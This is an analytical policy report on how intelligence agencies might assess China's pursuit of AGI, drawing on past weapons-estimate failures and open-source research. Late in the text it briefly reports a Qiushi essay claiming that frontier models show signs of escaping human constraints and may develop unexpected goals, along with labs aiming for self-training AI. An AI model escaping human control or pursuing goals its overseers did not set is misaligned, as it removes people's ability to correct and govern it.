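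Starting from the topic would not remove the danger, because an official with a settled view can pick convenient facts out of a general file just as easily. Working backwards at least leaves a record, provided that officials complete the sixth step. Collectors must look for the finding that would count against the policy if it is written into their requirements. As a further check, agencies can have a second team derive indicators for the opposite policy. If the team working on pacing asks how many Chinese laboratories are not pursuing AGI, collectors will look for evidence that the team working on speeding up had no reason to seek.

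An official can still tilt the result without changing the intelligence. If the official lowers the stated cost of speeding up from 20 to 5, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, and the starting estimate of 10 per cent justifies the policy before anyone has collected anything. Congress or a sceptical colleague can challenge the figure if it is written down. Analysts who know that the threshold is 20 per cent may also be tempted to shade their estimate, because 18 and 22 are both defensible but only 22 would justify the policy. The agencies could withhold the threshold until the analysts have submitted their estimate. But the analysts would then not know that another month spent separating 18 from 22 might decide the matter, while a month spent separating 3 from 7 would not.

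## What past estimates of rivals' weapons programmes got right and wrong

No agency has yet estimated how far a rival was from AGI and then learned whether it was right. The closest comparison is with estimates of the weapons programmes that states hid from one another in the twentieth century. In the five cases below, agencies both overestimated and underestimated rivals' programmes, and not always because they lacked information.

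### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt which warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make a bomb possible and hinted that Germany was interested. The evidence of German interest was slight. German chemists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Émigré physicists such as Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter, feared that Germany would keep its head start.

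Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. According to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, Germany's armaments minister and physicists expected the work to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons had higher priority for raw materials and workers.

The Allies took more than two years to find this out. The US Army's Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the front line through Italy, France and Germany to seize papers, uranium and physicists. In Strasbourg in November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the files of a leading German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. According to Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton thinks the effort succeeded because General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, also had central control of the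 spying on Germany's. That may be part of the reason, but Goudsmit could also enter the laboratories behind an advancing army, which no one assessing China will be able to do.

The finding at Strasbourg that Germany had given up on a bomb had very little effect on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The project took 0.4 per cent of national income in its most expensive year, and it continued even after Germany surrendered. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned when he learned that the Germans had given up. By then American leaders had a use for the bomb against Japan, and nobody had agreed beforehand that proof of German failure would stop the work.

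### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1 July 1949) gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Groves had predicted that it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought it would "never" happen.

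Some of the committee's evidence looked solid. It estimated that the Soviets had 1,325 to 2,150 tons of uranium oxide, with the lower figure more likely. Soviet engineers had already been extracting plutonium for months, and the committee had signs that the plant for doing so was finished. Those signs should have been alarming, but the committee allowed that it might have misread them, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had anything to process in it, as the Americans had done during the war.

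Much of the other material was poor. A CIA analysis described in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* drew on a few statements by Soviet officials and workers and on published technical literature, most of which went out of date within a year or two. Analysts also did not know how much Soviet spies had taken from the Manhattan Project, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. They therefore estimated the programme's timing as if Soviet scientists had to solve every problem themselves, when they had copied many of the solutions.

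The way the agencies were organised made their estimates worse. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, analysts in the CIA's estimates office were so preoccupied with Soviet intentions in general that nuclear work became marginal. Steury (2005) adds in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the office had cut itself off from almost all of the defence and foreign policy establishment.

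The United States failed to predict the first Soviet atomic test, but its aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days. Truman announced the test on 23 September 1949 and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. In November the Gaither Report, written by an official panel, warned of a coming "missile gap". Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later recalled that by the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

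The estimates rested on what Soviet factories could produce, and Nikita Khrushchev's boast that he was turning out missiles "like sausages" reinforced them. The factories probably could have produced that many, but Khrushchev had chosen not to build the clumsy first model in large numbers. The agencies had judged Soviet capability roughly correctly but badly misread Khrushchev's intentions. The Army and Navy had argued for much lower estimates but were overruled.

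Film from the Corona satellites, first recovered in August 1960, settled the matter. Photo-interpreters knew to look near railways because the Soviet missile was so bulky that its launch sites needed them. The agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers from 50 to 100 in June 1961 to only 10 to 25 in September. Ellsberg's memoir gives a still lower figure of four Soviet missiles, all at one site, compared with about forty American ones.

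The United States had already committed itself to a large missile force when the estimate was corrected, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. In October 1961 a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech that let the Soviet government know the United States had seen through its bluff. Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis. This is speculative, but it is a fair warning that a government can also do damage with a correct estimate.

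### Soviet biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviets then secretly built what Belfield calls the largest bioweapons programme in history. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and officially made vaccines and medicines.

Western agencies had a strong hint of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible. The West learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated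 the Biological Weapons Convention. For most of two decades, the West had no policy toward the programme because it did not know the programme existed.

Soviet leaders made the opposite mistake by fearing an American programme that no longer existed. According to Belfield, they believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat on the treaty, which was part of the reason the Soviets cheated.

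### Iraq in 2002

The October 2002 estimate, whose loose confidence language helped bring about today's rules, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for uranium centrifuges but Energy Department specialists thought were for artillery rockets. Reports of mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let the Americans question.

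American inspectors who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no weapons stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The agencies' pre-war estimate made it much easier for the administration to win support for the war, but it probably did not cause the war, since senators asked for it when the administration was already arguing for an invasion.

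Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, cautions that "intelligence failure" is less clear-cut than it seems, and Iraq is an example. Saddam Hussein had deceived nuclear inspectors before. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German nuclear estimates, notes that he also kept his capabilities deliberately unclear to deter Iran. It was therefore reasonable for analysts to suspect him in 2002. The estimate's main fault was that it sounded too certain when so much of it depended on the aluminium tubes and one defector.

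### How often were nuclear estimates right?

Five famous cases cannot give an error rate, because historians write more about disasters than about routine successes. Several scholars have tried to score the nuclear record more systematically, and their results differ widely. The best-known study is *Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount. Its forerunner, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried for nuclear weapons. Koch's *Weapons grade* reported Montgomery's count for those cases. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) scored individual assessments instead of countries. An essay at Good Authority, a political science site, covered British as well as American estimates.

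| Study | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery's count | American intelligence on 16 states thought to have sought the bomb | Nine overestimated |
| Miller | Nearly 200 American assessments of countries' nuclear intentions, 1957–66 | Close to 80% of the testable ones correct |
| Good Authority | British and American estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons | Well over 90% correct |

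The choice of cases explains part of the difference. Montgomery looked only at countries suspected of seeking the bomb, which were hard to assess. A wider sample includes countries that never sought it, and most of those are easy to assess. If ten countries out of 100 are seeking the bomb, an agency that reports "no programme" for all 100 is right 90 per cent of the time but misses all ten programmes.

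The studies also disagree about whether estimates tend to be too high or too low. *Misunderestimation* found that overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. The Good Authority essay found that underestimates have been about ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, with Iraq as an exception. Officials can't safely use this literature to decide whether to adjust an estimate of Chinese AI up or down.

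They also disagree on causes. *Misunderestimation* attributed the overestimates mainly to policy. Koch cites Montgomery's example of North Korea, where American warnings about a secret uranium programme became more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened. The example also shows that later evidence can change whether a warning looks like a false alarm. Montgomery thought the uranium assessment dubious in 2010, but that November North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges. The agencies were right that North Korea was pursuing enrichment, though they may still have exaggerated how far the programme had got in 2002.

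*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* found no general tendency to overestimate the nuclear programmes of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. Agencies did overestimate when they expected an arms race, for instance because a country's neighbour was arming. Analysts who view China as a competitor in an AI race already have a similar expectation. The study also found that more information about intentions did not by itself make estimates more accurate.

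Forecasts can also be hard to score. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded a device five years and four months later, so the forecast was correct but of very little use. In another report that year, the committee promised at least six months' warning of a weapons test, but acknowledged that India could prepare a mere demonstration in secret. Ministers got no such warning before the 1974 explosion.

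Miller's result is the most encouraging. American assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures, which they could do only after discovering them.

### What a good score on routine forecasts can show

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) has the best data on ordinary intelligence work. It covers 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' internal drafts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Outside experts then recorded what had happened.

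If a forecast above 50 per cent counts as "yes" and anything else as "no", the analysts were right 94 per cent of the time. Mandel and Barnes also used a stricter measure, the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score unambiguously, but including them worsened the average only to 0.090.

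The analysts were, if anything, too cautious. Events they thought likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they thought unlikely happened less often, particularly on hard questions. A later study by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern in 2,013 forecasts made in words such as "likely". By contrast, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, though two minutes of training improved their performance. One likely reason is that managers and colleagues reviewed the Canadian forecasts before anyone counted them, while nobody challenges an official's answers to a questionnaire.

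These results provide little evidence about how well analysts foresee rare technical surprises. The events in the Canadian study were not rare. Always forecasting their overall frequency would have scored 0.240, which means that they occurred in roughly 40 or 60 per cent of cases. Most were due to be settled within about a year, and they concerned elections, alliances and wars, subjects on which the analysts had long experience.

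The average can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose the same unit had given a 5 per cent chance to one more event, comparable to the Soviet test of 1949, and it had happened. That forecast would score about 0.90, close to the worst possible, but the unit's average would rise only from 0.0740 to 0.0745. A minister reading the scorecard would not notice the change, although that one forecast might matter more than the other 1,514 together.

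Calibration is also hard to check for rare events. If analysts give each of 50 possible breakthroughs a 2 per cent chance, they expect one to happen, but none or two would be unsurprising. Nobody could tell from those 50 outcomes whether the true chance had been 1 per cent or 4 per cent. No agency has even 50 comparable cases for AGI.

Mandel and Barnes showed that the Canadian unit could correct its excess caution afterwards by moving its forecasts closer to 0 or 100 per cent, changing 75 per cent to 90 and 25 per cent to 10. They advise other organisations not to copy this without studying their own record. The same adjustment could do real harm in AGI assessments. If the analyst raised her estimate to 25 per cent because a laboratory went silent, it would be cut to 10 because other analysts had been too cautious in forecasting Middle Eastern politics.

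### Why the same errors recur

Analysts fill gaps in their knowledge of a rival with what their own side would do. The committee of 1949 did this with the plutonium plant, and the CIA did it again in 1964. As the Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares* recounts, photographs showed that a Chinese test site would be ready within two months. The CIA discounted them because it assumed that China's bomb would use plutonium from one small reactor, which could not supply enough until mid-1965. China exploded a uranium bomb in October 1964.

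A related mistake is to assume that the rival sees risk the way one's own side does. In September 1962 Sherman Kent's office considered what the Soviet Union might send to Cuba next. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) reprints the office's conclusions, which mentioned light bombers and submarines as possibilities. The first nuclear missiles had already reached the island, but the office thought such a deployment unlikely because basing missiles abroad would break with Soviet practice and invite a dangerous American response.

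Worst-case thinking tends to produce overestimates instead. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a collection of essays on its Soviet analysis, describes professionals who hedged toward the most threatening plausible case. They reasoned that an underestimate could mean defeat, whereas an overestimate would only mean paying for too much insurance. They also treated Soviet plans as fixed and rarely considered that Moscow might be reacting to what Washington built. If it was, an exaggerated estimate could lead to an American build-up, and the Soviet response would make the estimate look right.

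Relying on few sources makes each of these habits more dangerous. Curveball's story fitted what analysts already believed about Iraq, so they questioned it less than they should have, and they had little independent reporting that could contradict it. With more sources the agencies might still have been wrong, as the study of India and Argentina suggests, but they would have had more chances to notice the error.

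Rivals have both exaggerated and hidden their weapons programmes. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength, Soviet officials disguised the bioweapons programme as medical work, and Saddam Hussein tried to persuade inspectors that he had no weapons while keeping Iran unsure. Analysts who expect rivals only to hide their capabilities will be easily fooled by one that exaggerates them.

Correcting one of these errors tends to produce the opposite error. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much larger than the agencies had thought, which made analysts less willing in 2002 to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had no weapons programme. Similarly, after the overestimates of the missile gap, American analysts underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build in the later 1960s.

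### Have mistaken races done more harm than missed threats?

Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, argue that fear of a race has itself driven dangerous programmes. In the 1940s and again in the 1950s, capable and well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy and pressed for a sprint, but the enemy was not sprinting. On their account, this brought forward the atomic bomb and the ICBM, and Soviet spies could then copy the American bomb. In his longer essay, Belfield guesses that the sprints advanced nuclear weapons by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by around five years. He worries that experts will one day persuade themselves of an "AGI gap" with China and press for another sprint.

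The argument is stronger for the bomb than for the missile. Belfield's own timeline shows that the United States tested an ICBM, unsuccessfully, in June 1957, five months before the Gaither Report. The United States would therefore have developed the missile anyway, and the false belief in a missile gap more plausibly increased the number deployed than hastened the invention. The earlier "bomber gap" fits the same pattern. In the mid-1950s American analysts expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built its own fleet up to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956 and made only 93 in total.

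Even for the bomb, Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were "surely right" to push for it in 1942, given how little they knew. If so, the mistake was failing to check later whether the race was real. An official could think a German bomb unlikely and still want insurance against Hitler being the only one to have it. The better lesson from their cases is that someone with the standing to be heard should keep asking whether the race is real after funding begins. Alsos correctly found that it was not, but the bomb project had no arrangement for acting on that finding.

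The threats that agencies missed support the opposite conclusion. The Soviet bomb, the missiles in Cuba and Biopreparat were all further along than the agencies believed. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) draws on the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in the 1970s that the United States had not instigated the arms race with the Soviet Union. If Wohlstetter was right, less alarming American estimates would have done little to restrain the Soviet Union.

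Nobody can add up the harm from overestimates and underestimates without knowing how the Cold War would have gone with better estimates. Some errors were easier to recover from than others, though. The United States could respond to the Soviet test within months because it already had a stock of bombs, but it could not undo the invention of the bomb or the invasion of Iraq. This is another reason to reserve the most demanding intelligence work for decisions a government can't reverse.

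### What carries over to AI

Analysts assessing AGI programmes are prone to almost the same human errors. An American analyst may assume that a Chinese laboratory would need as many chips as an American one, or that Beijing wants AGI as badly as Silicon Valley does. Bluffing may even be easier than it was with past weapons programmes. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a state can fake AI advances fairly easily and so lure others into expensive attempts to match something that may not be achievable.

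Progress toward AGI leaves less physical evidence than a nuclear weapons programme. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes mines, reactors or enrichment plants and usually years of work, and even then analysts misjudged the date by four years. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, judges that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, an amount Scher calls "effectively undetectable". Testing an idea at full scale takes far more computing power, so a large project would still leave traces unless the rival could hide its data centres.

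Private companies do most AI development, which Hastings-Woodhouse describes as a departure from nuclear weapons and space exploration. This helps analysts because companies, unlike Stalin's physicists, advertise and sell what they make. But it also means that a chip order or a hiring spree usually has an innocent explanation. In this respect, Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is a closer comparison than the atomic bomb. Its scientists used equipment that a vaccine maker would also own, and outsiders could learn its purpose only from someone inside.

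AI is also changing faster. The 1949 estimate was wrong by about four years, but an error of about one year would be longer than the entire American lead in AI, according to Chhabra's figures.

AGI will probably have no equivalent of the debris that American aircraft collected in 1949, which settled the argument within weeks and showed analysts exactly how wrong they had been. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, so the rival may not know at first what it has built. Without agreement on when a rival has succeeded, agencies will find it hard to learn from their mistakes in the way Miller thinks they did with nuclear weapons. They can still check their accuracy on narrower forecasts, such as whether a named Chinese laboratory will release a model that passes a particular test by June. A good record on those would be a reason to trust the analysts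 about next year's models, though not yet about AGI.

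## Open sources: research papers, plans, money and people

Much of the evidence about AI research is public. Open sources include anything an analyst can lawfully read or buy, such as journal papers, patents, grant lists, job advertisements, company accounts and leaders' speeches. An analyst can use them to learn who works on what, with whom, with whose funding and for what declared purpose, but will learn much less about a laboratory's best unreleased model. Open sources bear most directly on intentions, which satellite images cannot show.

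### How Georgetown researchers mapped Chinese work on general AI

Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to find out from public material who in China was taking which steps toward general AI (*China's Advanced AI Research*, 2022). They searched in Chinese because, in their experience, most of the valuable material never appears in English.

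They avoided the term AGI, which they thought too ambiguous and too tied to the human mind. They looked instead for work on "general AI", meaning software that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. They tracked three routes to it. The mainstream route trains large models on huge amounts of data. Brain-inspired research copies the principles, or even the detailed wiring, of biological brains. Brain-computer interfaces connect a person's nervous system to a machine and might make the pair more capable than either alone.

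The team began with a list compiled by hand from about a dozen kinds of source. They added Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired institutes, and authors found by searching Chinese journals for keywords. They put all of this into a database of people, organisations and the links between them. They then searched the database, along with a large collection of scholarly papers, the news and the wider internet, for keywords in both languages.

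Organisations qualified for the published list through their professional standing, achievements, publications and declared intentions. The list names 29 organisations, with ten entries for each of three routes and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation appearing twice. They include Huawei, whose five-year investment plan assumed general AI by 2030, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which planned to hire a thousand researchers, and a Shanghai hospital centre that wanted to treat depression with brain implants. Because the definition is so wide, the length of the list is a poor measure of how hard China is trying to build AGI.

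Hannas and colleagues proposed turning the database into a "watchboard" that would alert analysts to new developments as they appeared. Its indicators included bigger budgets, new buildings, suspicious purchases and the disappearance of important researchers or lines of research. A team of eleven or twelve people, most of them fluent in Chinese, could have run it. Hannas and colleagues say China has monitored foreign science this way since 1958 and employs about 100,000 people to do it.

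The authors admitted that nobody had a ready-made set of indicators for general AI, because experts disagreed about the goal and had no precedents. At first, therefore, the watchboard would record steps without measuring progress. The authors also did not compare China's future capabilities with other countries', so officials can't use the study to judge who is ahead.

### A hit in Xiamen and a miss in Wuhan

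Xiamen University was one of the study's test cases. Seth Baum's 2017 survey of AGI projects worldwide had dropped a project there, and the 2020 update by Fitzgerald and colleagues did not include the university either. When the CSET team searched again in 2021, they found a new AI institute at Xiamen, a professor discussing the "key to AGI", and a stream of papers on the subject. Xiamen researchers had written 93 papers with Tencent and 46 with Huawei.

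The CSET team concluded that the university was moving back toward AGI research, if it had ever left. They also conceded that they had not found a "hot" AGI programme and that the joint papers showed only that people were collaborating. Baum's surveys counted AGI projects, whereas the CSET team accepted papers, partnerships and statements of interest as signs of a project. An official comparing the two could mistake the CSET team's looser criteria for growth in Chinese AGI research.

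In May 2021 a new AI computing centre opened in Wuhan, and the Institute of Automation and Huawei announced plans for a "general artificial intelligence platform" there. The CSET researchers noticed this larger effort only later, although they already had several clues. One Wuhan University school had produced 1,249 AI papers in 2020, the second-highest total in China. A Wuhan neuroscientist had received a state grant of $10.2 million, which the team had left out of its totals as an outlier. That grant was worth more than all 69 grants for AI and brain research that the team had tallied for 2018.

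Excluding unusual grants from the data is risky in warning work, because the first trace of a large new effort would probably look like an outlier. In most research it is sensible, since such grants are often errors or special cases. An agency could have a second analyst review every figure the first one discards.

### What has changed since 2022

CSET's follow-up, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, looked at Chinese work on reasoning, common sense and other human mental abilities. According to thinktank.pk's *Think tank report uncovers China's remarkable AGI research* (2023), the researchers analysed more than 850 papers, 500 of them on routine applications, leaving roughly 350 on technologies that might lead to AGI. CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* says the researchers concluded that China was moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". Several hundred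 papers are good evidence that serious scientists are working on the subject, but weaker evidence of state policy, because scientists choose many of their own topics.

CSET's later study, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, defines general AI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills. This is close to the usual meaning of AGI and to the comparison with people that the 2022 authors had rejected, so the two studies' findings don't form a trend. Still, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Georgetown experts had given top American officials a presentation on China's plans.

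The companies that matter have changed too. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI's development and global governance, singles out three Chinese model makers: Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). None was among the 29 organisations of 2022, and DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist. However, the CSET team had recorded Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie as a strong proponent of AGI with a leading role at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). An analyst who followed people as well as institutions would have had a better chance of spotting Zhipu early.

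All three companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can test the models instead of relying on papers about them. But about two thirds of the groups on the 2022 list worked on brains, chips that imitate them, or brain-computer interfaces. If AGI came from one of those groups, analysts who watched only the chatbot makers would miss it.

### The United States and China on three levels

The Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that proposed regular net assessments, has tried to compare countries, which the CSET team did not do. Its early 2025 memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, compares the two countries on present technology, national ambition and infrastructure.

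| Level | Evidence for the United States | Evidence for China | Verdict in the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Most of the leading models; almost nine times China's private AI investment in 2023 | DeepSeek's V3, reported to beat some leading American models | United States leads for now |
| National ambition | No national programme named for AGI; a $2 billion military research campaign from 2018 | BAAI and BIGAI, both openly aiming at AGI; Xi Jinping's call to lead in AI by 2030 | China better organised |
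| Infrastructure | Chips, cloud services, top data centres | Electricity, 5G networks, over $100 billion pledged for semiconductors | Mixed |

Separating the levels is useful because a country can lead on one and trail on another. The verdict on ambition is the weakest. China gets credit for two institutes whose goals include AGI, while the much larger sums that American companies were spending on the same goal are counted under technology. If the question is which country is trying harder to build AGI, that money belongs under ambition, and counting it there could easily reverse the verdict.

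The memo's purpose also matters, because it recommends several American "moonshot" programmes modelled partly on the Manhattan Project, and that recommendation is more persuasive if a rival has a national programme. Its investment figures were already more than a year old at publication and are out of date by late 2026.

### The case that China is pursuing AGI as a state goal

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a "New Generation AI Development Plan" to lead the world in AI by 2030 and gain a "first mover advantage". Hannas and colleagues read the plan as laying the groundwork for general AI. They linked the two aims because, if AI can help build better AI, whoever gets there first may keep extending their lead. The ruling Politburo explicitly took up general AI in April 2023, according to *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy Sinolytics.

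Institutions and money followed the plan. BIGAI works under the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing, and its leaders described AGI as the focus of international AI competition in the coming decade. Shanghai backed a brain-research park with a budget of $1.5 billion. In a survey of authors at two 2015 machine-learning conferences, the median Chinese respondent expected human-level AI in 28 years and the median American in 76. Those forecasts are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, but scientists who think a goal is within reach have more reason to work on it.

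The CSET paper suggests that the Party's leaders may also need advanced AI just to keep control of information at home, since their opponents can use AI too. If so, Beijing would want very capable AI even if it had no interest in beating the United States.

### The case that Beijing mainly wants AI in use

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reach the opposite conclusion in a 2025 essay for The Wire China. They think most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see today's methods as promising but probably insufficient. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target. Their main programme, "AI+", promotes the use of AI across the economy to help the country move beyond low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

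Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, put it more bluntly in April, when he told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to put AI to practical use (Chan, 2026). His Brookings commentary, *China is running multiple AI races*, describes Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI.

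Chinese writers often describe their country's policy in similar terms. Di's *China's AI Strategy* contrasts a pragmatic Chinese focus on specialised systems that pay for themselves with speculative American bets on AGI, and compares the current boom to the dot-com bubble. Zhou treats AI mainly as a tool for raising productivity. Both may be describing the policy they want as much as the one they see.

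The companies' habit of publishing weights also supports this reading, because a government that wanted sole control of AGI would have good reason to stop its best laboratories from giving their models away. This evidence is limited because a company can publish one model and keep the next, and because free models win China goodwill and customers abroad.

Chan's argument offers only limited reassurance, because he attributes the emphasis on other races to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's preferences. If a chip shortage keeps Chinese companies from spending like American ones, their behaviour doesn't necessarily show what they want to do, and more chips might change their plans within months.

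### Self-improving models and the *Qiushi* essay

New evidence in 2026 complicated both readings. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. In November Tang Jie called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned of the risks to human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

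These companies are openly aiming at something close to the "intelligence recursion" that worries defenders of MAIM. An analyst can learn of this aim without a spy, but the announcements don't show whether the companies are succeeding. She can record what Zhipu promised and, when its next model comes out, check how much of the training people still had to do.

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The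 journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it is unlikely to have slipped past the editors.

The essay does not use the term AGI, but it suggests that people close to the Party leadership take very powerful AI seriously. This counts somewhat against the view that Beijing regards AI as just a tool for factories. The essay is much less useful for judging whether China is racing, because a government that believed in an intelligence explosion might hurry to get there first or slow down for fear of losing control. The author does not ask for a slowdown, and wants industry to have room to experiment, AI to serve the real economy, and governments to set safety red lines.

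There are other reasons to read the essay cautiously. It came out three days before Xi met President Trump, and its author blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. A warning about shared danger supports China's case for global rules made through the United Nations, whether or not its leaders are worried about that danger. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The passage is most useful for assessing whether Chinese leaders would accept limits, which pacing depends on. Agencies can now compare this public statement with what officials say in private.

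### What the Chinese words mean

Much of the dispute over China's aims is about the meaning of one phrase, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). It is the standard translation of "artificial general intelligence", but is literally closer to "general artificial intelligence". In the hundreds of Chinese documents that Hannas and colleagues examined, writers used it for AI with broader abilities than today's, which might fall short of human intelligence, match it or exceed it. In the follow-up study, CSET translated the phrase as "General Purpose AI", which many English readers would take to mean an ordinary chatbot.

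A translator can therefore make the same sentence alarming or dull. The Politburo discussed the subject five months after ChatGPT came out, and its members may have been thinking of a machine that matches human abilities or of a Chinese competitor to ChatGPT. An analyst who writes "the Politburo endorsed AGI" has chosen the first meaning without telling the reader.

Chinese readers also differ over the *Qiushi* essay's phrase for an intelligence explosion, 智能爆发, which some take as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The 2022 study's keyword list translates "intelligence explosion" as 知识爆炸, literally "knowledge explosion", so a search for that phrase would miss the essay's most important sentence. The list also includes "relative strength index (RSI)", a measure that stock traders use, probably because recursive self-improvement has the same initials. The list's term for "autonomous learning"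 does occur in the essay's opening line, but it is also everyday Chinese for students studying on their own, so an analyst who relied on it would get far too many articles about schools.

Errors like these take little effort to fix if a fluent specialist checks the list every few months. Foreign readers have a similar problem with Trump's term "super intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said, days before Trump signed the order, that it attached importance to his adoption of the term.

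### Reasons to discount what people say

Since the 2017 plan, Chinese scientists seeking funding have had good reason to mention general AI, and companies can use the term to attract investors and staff. In 2021, Tencent's researchers described a game-playing program as "a seed" of general AI. If 95 per cent of laboratories within a year of AGI declared it as their goal, and 80 per cent of the rest did too, a declaration would raise an analyst's estimate that a laboratory was that close only from 10 per cent to 12. Spending is harder to fake, but a budget line marked "AI" may cover almost any kind of work.

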